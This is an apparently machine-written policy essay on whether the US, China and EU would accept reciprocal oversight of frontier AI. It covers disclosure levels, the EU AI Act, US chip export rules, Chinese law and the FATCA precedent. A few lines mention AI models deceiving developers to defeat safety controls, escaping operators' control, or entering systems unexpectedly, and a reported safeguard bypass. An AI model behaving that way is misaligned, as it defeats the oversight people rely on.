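# Would the Major AI States Join Reciprocal International Oversight of Frontier AI?

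## What reciprocal oversight of frontier AI would require of a state

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents that run on them (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help). A small number of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, develop these systems. Governments want to know what the systems can do, above all whether they would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Some governments already impose rules on foreign companies. The EU AI Act places duties on foreign firms that offer models in the European market, and US export controls still apply to advanced chips after they reach buyers abroad.

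Under reciprocal oversight, a government that asks a foreign developer for the results of a biological-weapons test would have to let other governments see the same results for its own developers. If Washington wanted to know what an unreleased Chinese model can do, it would have to tell Beijing what an unreleased American one can do. Whether the United States, China and the European Union would agree depends a good deal on what they would have to hand over.

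An oversight regime is a standing arrangement through which governments or an international body obtain information about AI development and check it. It is reciprocal if each member owes the others the same kind of disclosure or access that it receives. The EU Act and the export controls are instead extraterritorial rules, meaning domestic rules that bind conduct, firms or goods abroad. A state that makes such a rule owes foreigners nothing in return.

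Any regime also needs a rule for when a company must report, and the proposals differ on what it should be. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a Beijing-based body whose contributors include Chinese technology firms and several European researchers, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, favoured a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which he described as an emerging standard, because a developer knows the size of a training run in advance, whereas a government often learns what a model can do only after training ends. But size is an unreliable guide to ability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieved results comparable to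 Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

### Reciprocity on paper, in information and in burden

Suppose that Northland has six frontier developers and Southland has one. They sign an agreement that requires each government to share the safety-test results of every frontier model that companies train on its soil. The agreement is formally reciprocal because both governments accept the same duties. In the first year, however, Northland hands over eighteen sets of results and receives one. This is partly because Southland does much of its work in military laboratories, and the agreement contains a national security exclusion, a clause that lets a state withhold sites or information on security grounds. This imbalance doesn't show which state bears the greater burden. Northland is ahead, and its reports contain more that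 a rival could use, but Southland's single report may reveal most of what its civilian industry can do.

A government can complain that an agreement is unfair in one of these senses while its partner truthfully replies that the agreement is equal in another. Distinguishing the senses makes much of the argument over past disclosure regimes easier to follow.

### Five levels of disclosure

"Oversight" can mean anything from a meeting of officials to an inspector in a server hall, so it helps to split the range into five levels, from least to most intrusive.

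| Level | What a state hands over |
|---|---|
| 1. Dialogue | Its views on the risks, a general account of its safety rules, the names of officials to call |
| 2. Incident notification | A report that a system has caused or nearly caused harm: which system, what happened, how severe |
| 3. Shared testing methods and joint tests | Test tasks, procedures and scoring; for a joint test, access to the model as well |
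| 4. Routine exchange of information on models and training | Lists of frontier models, evaluation results, records of training compute |
| 5. Inspection | Entry to a data centre, or access to the chips and logs inside it |

At each level, a state expects some harm if the information it discloses reveals military or commercial secrets. For dialogue, that harm is small. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines what a rival could gain from four kinds of technical cooperation. It finds agreed protocols, such as written safety procedures and common definitions of an incident, among the safest, since they mostly set down what every party already knows. The exception is detailed guidance on national security topics, which governments can leave off the agenda. From dialogue that does so, a rival would probably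 learn little more than what the other side worries about.

An incident report reveals more specific information. The World Internet Conference suggests common fields for such reports, covering a description of the incident, the systems involved, and the type and severity of harm, as well as specialist contact points across borders with deadlines for a response. A rival would learn from a completed report that a particular system failed and, if the report is useful to defenders, roughly how. If the developer has not yet fixed the weakness, the report could also help an attacker, so the parties would have to agree on which details stay confidential. Few countries have much practice at this. Of the 24 countries in the same study, more than half have relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and sharing test protocols, but fewer than 30% have them for notifying one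 another of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. The study relies on public information up to 31 August 2026, so it would miss an undisclosed channel between two security services.

Sharing methods for testing AI models can help a rival state. To find out the worst a model can do, testers use elicitation techniques, which draw out its best performance on a dangerous task. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the instruction to "think step by step", which began as a way of prompting models, raised their scores on many tasks and later went into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A state that shares such a technique may help its rival improve its own models. A good test of a dangerous capability also gives anyone who wants that capability a way to measure progress towards it, and a test of offensive cyber skills may itself contain sensitive knowledge. Tests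 for false or biased output carry little of this risk. In a joint test, the partner may also need privileged access to the model and to the systems that run the test, and could tamper with either. The US and British AI safety institutes have tested models together, but the two countries are allies.

At the fourth level, disclosure is regular, so a rival can track trends. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, describes a possible rule requiring developers to disclose all frontier models, their training compute and their evaluation results. Belfield would have companies notify their government before a large training run and describe the security around it, and would later add usage reports from the largest data centres. If governments exchanged all this, each could see how large the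 other's next model would be, roughly when it would arrive, and in which dangerous fields it was strong. A compute figure alone reveals less than the evidence for it. Training compute depends on the model's design and the quantity of training data, so a partner checking the figure will ask about both. Algorithms and data are among the secrets that developers guard most closely, along with the model weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who copies them can run).

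Inspection exposes the most, because a person who comes to count chips also sees other things. Bucknall and colleagues mention the installed hardware, its vulnerabilities and the building's security systems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives inspectors specific monitoring tasks and makes them employees of a verification authority, but they would still see more than their tasks require. Baker and colleagues divide the checking into two jobs, confirming that the declared computing work is what the state claims and establishing that no undeclared work goes on elsewhere. The second job is likely to cause more trouble between states that distrust each other, since it may lead inspectors to ask about places the state never offered to show.

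Oversight can be designed to reveal fewer secrets. Under managed access rules, an inspector can confirm a fact while sensitive items stay hidden. The Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another fly observation aircraft over their territory, similarly allowed the aircraft to carry only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. For AI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that companies build AI data centres apart from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors visiting them learn nothing about the other sites. Baker and colleagues hope that devices on or next to the chips could eventually do much of the checking without showing anyone the model, but in 2025 they expected that a determined state could get round such devices until much more research had been done.

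The order of the five levels is approximate. A method for testing offensive cyber skills may be more sensitive than a yearly total of training compute, so a state could reasonably agree to share the total but not the method.

A state's unilateral alternative to joining is what it can learn or enforce through its own laws, markets and intelligence services. Even outsiders with no official access can learn a fair amount. *Huawei Horinger*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, uses satellite images, company disclosures and a model of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and draws 170 megawatts for its computers. Washington would presumably learn little if China declared the size of that site, but satellite images don't show what the chips are doing.

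### Where the developers and the chips are

The United States and China matter far more than the other countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, from customs records and production data, that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's Horinger site has about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025.

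The developers are concentrated in the same places. Belfield estimated in 2024 that oversight could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. In a dashboard that the writer Dror Poleg built on Epoch's database of notable models as of August 2026, the United States and China account for almost all estimated frontier training compute. The database omits any models its compilers did not find, but no other source here suggests that a third country is comparable. The European Union's main asset is its market. Taiwan matters because one company there, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

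An oversight regime would therefore need both countries, because the United States has most of the relevant computing power and China is its only serious rival. The same figures show that equal rules would burden the United States more. If inspectors visited the two countries in proportion to their chips, they would check about seven American chips for every Chinese one. But the United States might also learn more, because less is known about China's computing power. A Federal Reserve staff note (2026) treats its Chinese compute data as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is generally opaque.

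Epoch AI's ownership count excludes computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad and chips smuggled into China, and both complicate what China would have to declare. When a Chinese developer trains a model on rented machines in a third country, the agreement would have to settle which government has to report it. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of the country's total. If the median is close to correct, an honest Chinese declaration would show American officials how far their export controls had failed, and perhaps through which suppliers.

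### Signing, ratifying, implementing and complying

A government can agree to all this and still not do it, because signing, ratifying, implementing and complying with a treaty are separate choices, often made by different people. Signing usually signals an intention to join. Ratifying is the state's formal consent to be bound. Implementing means passing the laws and giving an agency the powers that the treaty requires. Complying means delivering the reports or admitting inspectors, year after year.

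The gap between signing an agreement and carrying it out is unusually wide in the United States. The Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted it down in 1999, and the United States has never ratified it. A president may instead conclude an executive agreement without the Senate, but a successor can usually abandon it. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some obligations, even in a ratified treaty, do not become enforceable domestic law until Congress legislates, and that the president cannot make them enforceable by order.

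Governments would have difficulty sharing information about frontier AI because private companies hold most of it. A US president who promised Beijing the test results of every American frontier model would first need the legal power to get them from the developers. China's government could probably get such information from its own companies more easily, although the standing committee of its legislature formally ratifies important treaties. The European Union's institutions can conclude agreements, but national security remains the responsibility of the member states.

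Some international regimes work without a formal treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses one as a possible model, the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common standards against money laundering and review one another's performance. A treaty does not guarantee compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate that many AI proposals use as a model, relies on the consent of its member states and cannot enforce its findings on its own.

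AI provides only a short record of how states respond when asked for the same disclosure they ask of others. The record is longer for bank accounts, company audits, nuclear sites, and chemical and biological facilities. In each of these fields, a major state faced a demand for disclosure that it also made, or could have made, of others. Domestic technology rules and the new AI bodies and dialogues raise the same problem today. In all these cases the demand became a serious political issue, so they are better evidence of the terms on which states accept disclosure than of how often they accept it.

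## Domestic AI rules that reach beyond the border

The European Union, the United States and China all apply their own laws to foreign AI companies, but they regulate different things. The EU regulates the sale of models in Europe, and the United States mainly regulates chips. China regulates services offered to the Chinese public, as well as data and materials leaving the country. What a government regulates largely determines what it learns. A regulator with power over sales can ask for a model's test results, while power over chips mainly lets a regulator learn where they are.

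### The European Union: documents in return for market access

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. (A provider is a firm that develops a system or model and markets it under its own name.) The article also covers companies abroad when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) gives the example of a European lender that relies on a credit score calculated by a company in Lagos or Nairobi. The paper adds that contracts extend the Act's reach beyond its text, since European customers may demand audit rights and evidence of testing from suppliers that the Act does not clearly bind.

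The EU AI Act affects frontier developers mainly through its rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in credit scoring, will not start until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. An annex lists the required contents, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, training computation and the origin of its data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a systemic risk. That threshold is a tenth of the one Belfield favoured. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold,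 or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

A provider outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative inside it before the model goes on sale. The representative keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must give up the role and tell the AI Office why. The Commission can therefore deal with someone subject to European law even when the developer has no office in Europe. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses a systemic risk. The exemption matters for Chinese companies because many of them release their models openly.

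The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and further information, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and ask for access to source code. If a provider refuses or misleads it, the Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the provider to withdraw the model from the market. This power is an example of market-access leverage, the threat to close a market or cut off a key input unless a firm or state discloses information.

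The Act gives the EU leverage only over companies that want to sell in Europe. It exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer that keeps its best model in-house may not have to tell EU regulators anything about it. Article 2 also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the systems a rival government would most like to know about.

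Article 78 governs what the Commission may do with the material afterwards. Officials must protect trade secrets, source code and security interests, and may request only what they strictly need. The Commission and the member states may, but need not, exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have concluded a confidentiality arrangement with them that guarantees adequate protection. The EU could probably defend an arrangement with Britain or the United States, but one with China would be much harder to justify to the American developers whose secrets the material would contain.

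### The United States: control of chips

The United States has no federal equivalent of these documentation duties. It reaches abroad through export controls, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad falls under American jurisdiction if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Since chip factories everywhere depend on American tools and design software, a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia without touching American soil may still need a licence from BIS. The rules still apply to the chip once it is inside a foreign server.

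Until recently these controls had a large gap, because Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent time on them in other countries' data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. In mid-November, BIS (2026) released a rule to close the gap, which took effect on 19 November.

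The rule requires a licence if a supplier knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At ordinary efficiency, those chips would need roughly ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the rule covers arrangements far too small to train a frontier model.

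Under the rule, a foreign data centre that starts using chips it already owns to serve a restricted customer will need American permission, and those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the requirement covers remote access used to train models for restricted companies, even if those companies never rent the machines themselves.

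The rule requires companies to collect information that BIS previously lacked. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are directly or indirectly Chinese-owned, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-headquartered buyers if the supplier files monthly reports. These reports name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. Washington thus gets a running count of some of the chips abroad, and can learn who rents others, without any agreement with the host government. The records don't show what the resulting models can do. The same rule abolished an unenforced Biden-era control on model weights.

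BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or trade blacklisting, according to The Vanguard USA. The same outlet reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose chip imports and power use. It is unclear whether American pressure caused the Malaysian decision, but the disclosures would give the Malaysian government information that Washington wants.

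Lawyers dispute whether BIS has the authority to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also lobbied for a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority. It now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. If a court disagreed, the United States would lose part of its new information about Chinese computing abroad and would have somewhat more reason to want China to declare that computing.

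In June 2026, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign national, in the United States or abroad. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

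The dispute was over a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. If the company did not have the evidence in writing, foreign governments with affected users are unlikely to have received more. The wording of the order quoted in Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* has no exception for foreign officials. If the Commission had been testing Fable 5 that week, the order as worded would have ended the test.

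American states have begun to require some of the disclosure that the federal government does not. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, regardless of where the developers have their headquarters. All of them must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety frameworks and send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers models developed or deployed in the state and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. On paper, both laws could bind a large Chinese developer, although neither state could easily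 collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

California's law lets the state forward incident reports to the federal government but doesn't list foreign governments among the recipients. The state also could not join an international oversight regime, because the U.S. Constitution bars states from making treaties, and from making any other agreement with a foreign power without Congress's consent.

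### China: public services at home and information leaving the country

The World Internet Conference lists separate Chinese rules for generative AI services, labels on AI-generated content, human-like chat services and AI agents. The most important for foreign developers are the 2023 interim measures on generative AI. They apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, but exempt companies and institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. Regulators can ask about the source and amount of the training data and how the company labelled it. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can have it blocked.

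These are broad powers over a company that wants to sell to Chinese consumers. But the main American frontier developers generally do not offer their models in China, so Beijing learns very little about them through these measures.

Other Chinese laws control information and goods leaving the country. The Data Security Law claims jurisdiction over data handling abroad that harms China's national security. Its Article 36 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval. A request from the AI Office may not count as law enforcement, but a Chinese developer that received one would have good reason to ask Beijing before responding. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology and data as well as goods. It allows China to pursue foreigners who break its rules and to take matching measures against a country that abuses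 export controls.

China has copied the American technique. In October 2025, it announced that some foreign-made products would need a Chinese licence if certain Chinese rare earths made up even 0.1% of their value, with special scrutiny for advanced chips. It suspended the measure the following month as part of a trade truce with the United States. Like the American chip rules, the measure would have required companies to describe their supply chains and end users to a foreign government.

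### One American model and three governments

Suppose a Californian developer with revenue of several billion dollars trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The developer sells access throughout the EU and does not operate in China.

The developer first sends the Commission the two-week notification. It also appoints a representative, perhaps in Dublin, to hold the documentation. If the developer has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, it sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards around the time of release. It gives European businesses that build products on the model a shorter description of its abilities and limits, and it publishes a summary of the training data. After a serious incident, the developer reports to the AI Office and may also have to report to California's government.

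| What a government might want | European Commission | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a large model is coming | Required | Only if the developer volunteers it | Nothing |
| Training compute and model design | On request | Only if the developer volunteers it | Nothing beyond what is public |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | On request | Through voluntary pre-release review | Whatever the developer publishes |
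| Report of a serious incident | Required | From California, if the state forwards it | Nothing by law |
| Facts about a model kept inside the laboratory | Usually nothing | Only if the developer or California supplies them | Nothing |

Neither Washington nor Beijing gets anything in return for what the European Commission learns. Washington could ask for a copy of the Commission's file on an American company, but that would require a confidentiality arrangement, and it would be simpler to ask the company. The arrangement would be more useful to Washington for learning about Chinese developers. If one of them placed a frontier model on the EU market, the Commission could demand its test results and details of its training compute, which American law gives Washington no comparable way to get. Beijing would presumably see the risk and might discourage its developers from releasing their best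 models in Europe.

The example also shows that the EU would bear little of the harm from passing the file on. Few European developers build models at the frontier scale, so most of what the AI Office holds about the frontier concerns foreign companies, and sharing it would reveal mainly American secrets. The EU could offer this information in negotiations, but the US government would have grounds to object.

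### What each government could pass on

The US federal government requires few reports from AI developers, which limits what it can share with other governments. President Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed a new order that, according to PPC Land (2026), sets up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described it as an important step, though they had little reason to object because they could decline the review.

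The White House Accord followed in September, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates, which *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) lists. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and to announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

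None of these milestones is a deadline for reporting to the government. The auditors work for the companies, and the committees belong to the companies' boards. Still, a later law or agreement could require companies to hand over the audit reports. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and that they stressed the need for standards for auditing the controls. A common standard would at least make the companies' audits comparable. If each auditor chooses its own tests, a foreign government would find the results hard to use even if Washington offered them.

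China's position is almost the reverse. Its regulators can make companies disclose a good deal about the services they offer to the public, but under its secrecy and data laws, sharing any of that information abroad is a political decision. A foreign government would have little way to check whether the information it received was complete.

Many governments outside the three powers would have no file to send. The best available count comes from the World Internet Conference's study of 24 countries, cited earlier. A group centred on Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance wrote it, and Zeng Yi of both institutions led the programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent contributed, but no American frontier developer did. The study disclaims any ranking of countries and publishes no overall scores, which removes one obvious way such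 a group might favour its host.

The researchers used laws, official announcements and other public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. They grouped the questions under 22 indicators and placed each country in one of five tiers for every indicator, based on whether it had certain key arrangements and had acted on them. The top two tiers count as "relatively stable". Sixteen of the 24 countries reach those tiers for setting technical standards, but only six do for reporting incidents and near misses, and seven for sharing such information across borders.

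More countries have stable arrangements for sharing across borders than for reporting at all, partly because of how the study's indicators work. A country can earn credit for cross-border sharing by belonging to a network of cyber-emergency teams or by signing a joint safety notice, neither of which requires companies to report anything. So even seven is probably a generous estimate of the countries that could send a partner regular reports of AI incidents. The study also credits France, Germany and Italy with the same EU regulations, so it covers fewer than 24 independent legal systems.

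### Substitute for a regime, or machinery for one

One could argue that rules of this kind make reciprocal oversight unnecessary. The EU already has the right to documents about every frontier model sold in Europe and has promised nothing in return. The United States can trace many of the world's chips through the companies that make and sell them, much as it used access to its financial system to find Americans' bank accounts abroad. Each new rule gives the state that makes it a better alternative to an agreement. On this view, a government would be foolish to trade its own secrets for information it can compel foreign firms to provide.

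Domestic rules cannot give rival states the information they most want about each other. Neither Washington nor Beijing can use its own law to learn what an unreleased model in the other's laboratories can do, or whether one recently escaped its operators' control. American chip rules do not reveal how China uses the chips it makes itself, so Washington will learn less from them as China relies more on domestic chips. Denying China foreign chips gives it a strong reason to make that shift. As a substitute for international oversight, domestic rules therefore serve Brussels, which mostly wants to know about products on its own market, better than they serve the United States and China, which would have to be at the centre of any oversight regime.

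On the opposite argument, domestic law is the foundation of an international arrangement. Any regime that asks governments for incident reports needs companies that are required to report, an office to receive the reports, and some agreement on what counts as an incident. Europe and California have built all three for their own purposes. The World Internet Conference recommends that countries keep their own systems but make their evaluation results, incident categories and emergency procedures compatible. It would begin with exchanges about testing methods and joint evaluations, and only gradually explore whether countries could accept one another's results.

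The recommendation seems right about what a regime needs, but existing laws fit together less well than it implies. The EU's main threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while California's is 10<sup>26</sup>. Their definitions of an incident also differ. In California, a model that deceives its developer to defeat safety controls can count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is harmed. The EU Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual damage, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. California regulators might therefore receive a report of the case that most worries safety researchers, while EU regulators never do.

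Some extraterritorial rules aren't designed for cooperation. The United States uses the November chip rule to gather information about Chinese companies so that it can deny them computing power. A Chinese official asked to supply the same information voluntarily would expect Washington to use it the same way. The rule therefore probably makes Chinese declarations of computing power less likely, though that could change if the United States offered access to chips in return for disclosure.

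The machinery argument is more convincing for incident reports, where compatible forms and a few agreed exclusions could achieve much. Washington and Beijing announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but American developers have no federal duty to report them. Unless Congress passes a reporting law or a president restores compulsory reporting of the kind Biden ordered, US officials who wanted to tell Beijing about a failure at an American laboratory would depend on the developer's goodwill, a state agency or American intelligence to learn of it.

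## Bank-account information: the United States demanded disclosure and stayed out of the common standard

In 2010 the United States passed a law that made foreign banks report their American customers. Other governments used it as the basis for a common standard, under which more than 100 countries and territories now tell one another about their residents' bank accounts. The United States endorsed the idea in 2014 but never joined, and it still relies on its own law instead.

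This is the closest of the historical cases to the AI question. The United States asked other governments for bank-account information, promised in writing to work towards sending back as much, and then had to decide whether to send it.

### How a 30% tax made foreign banks report

The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. Before the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), it could ask many governments about a particular taxpayer, but these requests were little use if it didn't know the taxpayer had a hidden account. Under FATCA, a foreign bank must register with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, and work out which of its customers are American. It then reports their personal details, account balances and income every year, without waiting for a request.

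If a bank does not comply, American payers must withhold 30% of certain payments to it. A Luxembourg bank due $10 million in interest from the United States might receive $7 million. The tax falls on the bank's own American income, so even a bank with few American customers has a strong reason to report them. The United States later used another form of this market-access leverage to gain access to the audit files of Chinese companies.

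Many banks could not obey FATCA without breaking secrecy or privacy laws at home, so the Treasury offered their governments agreements that removed the conflict. Under a Model 1 agreement, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the information to the IRS. Under Model 2, they report to the IRS directly. Governments had good reason to sign because an agreement greatly reduced the risk that their banks would face the 30% tax. Noked's 2019 *Michigan Law Review* essay, *Should the United States Adopt CRS?*, counts 92 Model 1 and 11 Model 2 agreements signed by June of that year.

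Model 1 has a reciprocal version and a non-reciprocal version, under which the United States sends nothing back. *US releases model intergovernmental agreement to fight tax evasion* (Schreiber, 2012) reports that the Treasury reserved the reciprocal version for countries that already had a tax treaty or an information agreement with the United States. The Treasury would also decide, country by country, whether a partner could keep the data confidential and use it only for tax. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom helped to develop the model.

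### What Washington receives and what it sends back

Even the reciprocal version is far from equal. The table compares what a partner's tax authority sends to the IRS with what the IRS sends in return.

| Information | Partner to the IRS | IRS to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and tax number of the account holder | Yes | Yes, if the account is reportable at all |
| Account number and name of the bank | Yes | Yes, if the account is reportable at all |
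| Balance or value of the account | Yes | No |
| Interest on bank deposits | Yes | Only for individuals who earn $10 or more a year |
| Dividends and other income | Yes | Only some income from American sources |
| Proceeds from selling investments | Yes | No |
| People who control a company that holds the account | Yes, if they are American | No |

Suppose a German resident deposits $1 million with a bank in Miami and earns $40,000 in interest. The IRS tells the German authorities about the interest, from which they could estimate the size of the deposit. If she instead opens the account through a Panamanian company she owns, the IRS tells them nothing. It also tells them nothing if the account is in her own name but holds only French shares, because the dividends don't come from an American source. If an American used either arrangement in Frankfurt, Germany would still report the American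 and the value of the account to the IRS.

In Article 6(1) of the reciprocal model agreement, as Noked quotes it, the United States acknowledges the imbalance and accepts "the need to achieve equivalent levels of reciprocal automatic information exchange". It also commits to adopting regulations and supporting legislation to reach those levels. This is only a promise to try, so a partner would struggle to prove a breach. Noked writes that the US government had taken no such steps by 2019, although his footnote records that the Obama administration proposed full reciprocity to Congress, which rejected it.

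### How other governments built a standard on the American law

Once foreign banks had to find their American customers, looking for German or Japanese ones as well cost less. Other governments wanted the same information about their own taxpayers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, drew up the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) with support from the G20 and introduced it in 2014. The CRS took most of its definitions and checking procedures from FATCA and its reporting route from Model 1.

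Under the CRS, for example, a bank in Canada reports a British resident's account to the Canadian tax authority, which sends the report to Britain. Mondaq's *CRS 2.0 And CARF Explained* lists the report's contents: the holder's identity and tax number, the people who control certain companies, the balance on 31 December, and the income and sale proceeds paid into the account. The United States receives essentially the same items under FATCA. The main difference is that the CRS sorts people by tax residence, while FATCA also covers American citizens who live abroad. The CRS also has no withholding tax to punish a country that stays out.

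On 6 May 2014 the United States endorsed automatic exchange in a declaration with the other OECD members and several other governments. The signatories accounted for more than 90% of the world's exports of financial services. The Center for Global Development's *Joining the Club* (2014) called this an important change, because FATCA had begun as strictly one-way. But the ministerial declaration was not binding, and *Joining the Club* doubted that Congress would agree, partly because states such as Delaware resisted disclosing who owns companies.

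Forty-nine jurisdictions began exchanging information in 2017 and 51 more in 2018. A further 27 have since committed to starting between 2019 and 2027, according to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard*. Most of these are developing countries that have no financial centre and want the information for their own tax collection. The Center for Global Development had feared that strict reciprocity would shut such countries out, since few could afford the computer systems needed to send data back. It proposed letting them receive data without sending any for about five years. Other members, such as the Cayman Islands, which has no income tax, send information and ask for none.

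*Rethinking the United States’s Approach to Fighting Tax Evasion*, a law journal article from late 2025, describes the United States as the only G20 country not taking part in the common standard.

### Why the United States did not join

The most immediate obstacle was legal authority. The Treasury can send abroad only what it may lawfully collect, and American law does not require banks to collect most of what the CRS covers. Congress would have to order banks to identify foreign customers and the people behind foreign customers' companies, and to report both groups to the IRS. It refused to do so under Obama. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who regards the sharing of account data as a breach of privacy, has held up tax treaties since 2011. A protocol to the convention on which most CRS members base their exchanges is among those still awaiting approval.

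Congress never expressly authorised the FATCA agreements either. The Treasury concluded them on its own, and a federal appeals court dismissed a constitutional challenge because the plaintiffs, who included Paul, lacked standing. A president could arrange to receive account data from a hundred countries without going back to Congress, but could not offer them the same data in return. A president who wanted to exchange AI test results would face the same obstacle.

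American banks also had money at stake. In 2012 the Treasury required them to report interest paid to foreign individuals from countries with which the United States had an information agreement (the $10 entry in the table). Bankers' associations in Florida and Texas, where many Latin Americans keep their savings, sued to stop the rule, arguing that depositors would take their money elsewhere. A judge upheld it in 2014, and an appeals court later dismissed the case on procedural grounds. The common standard also covers account balances and companies, so banks had much more to fear from it. Noked suggests that some worried more about losing this business than about the cost of new reporting systems.

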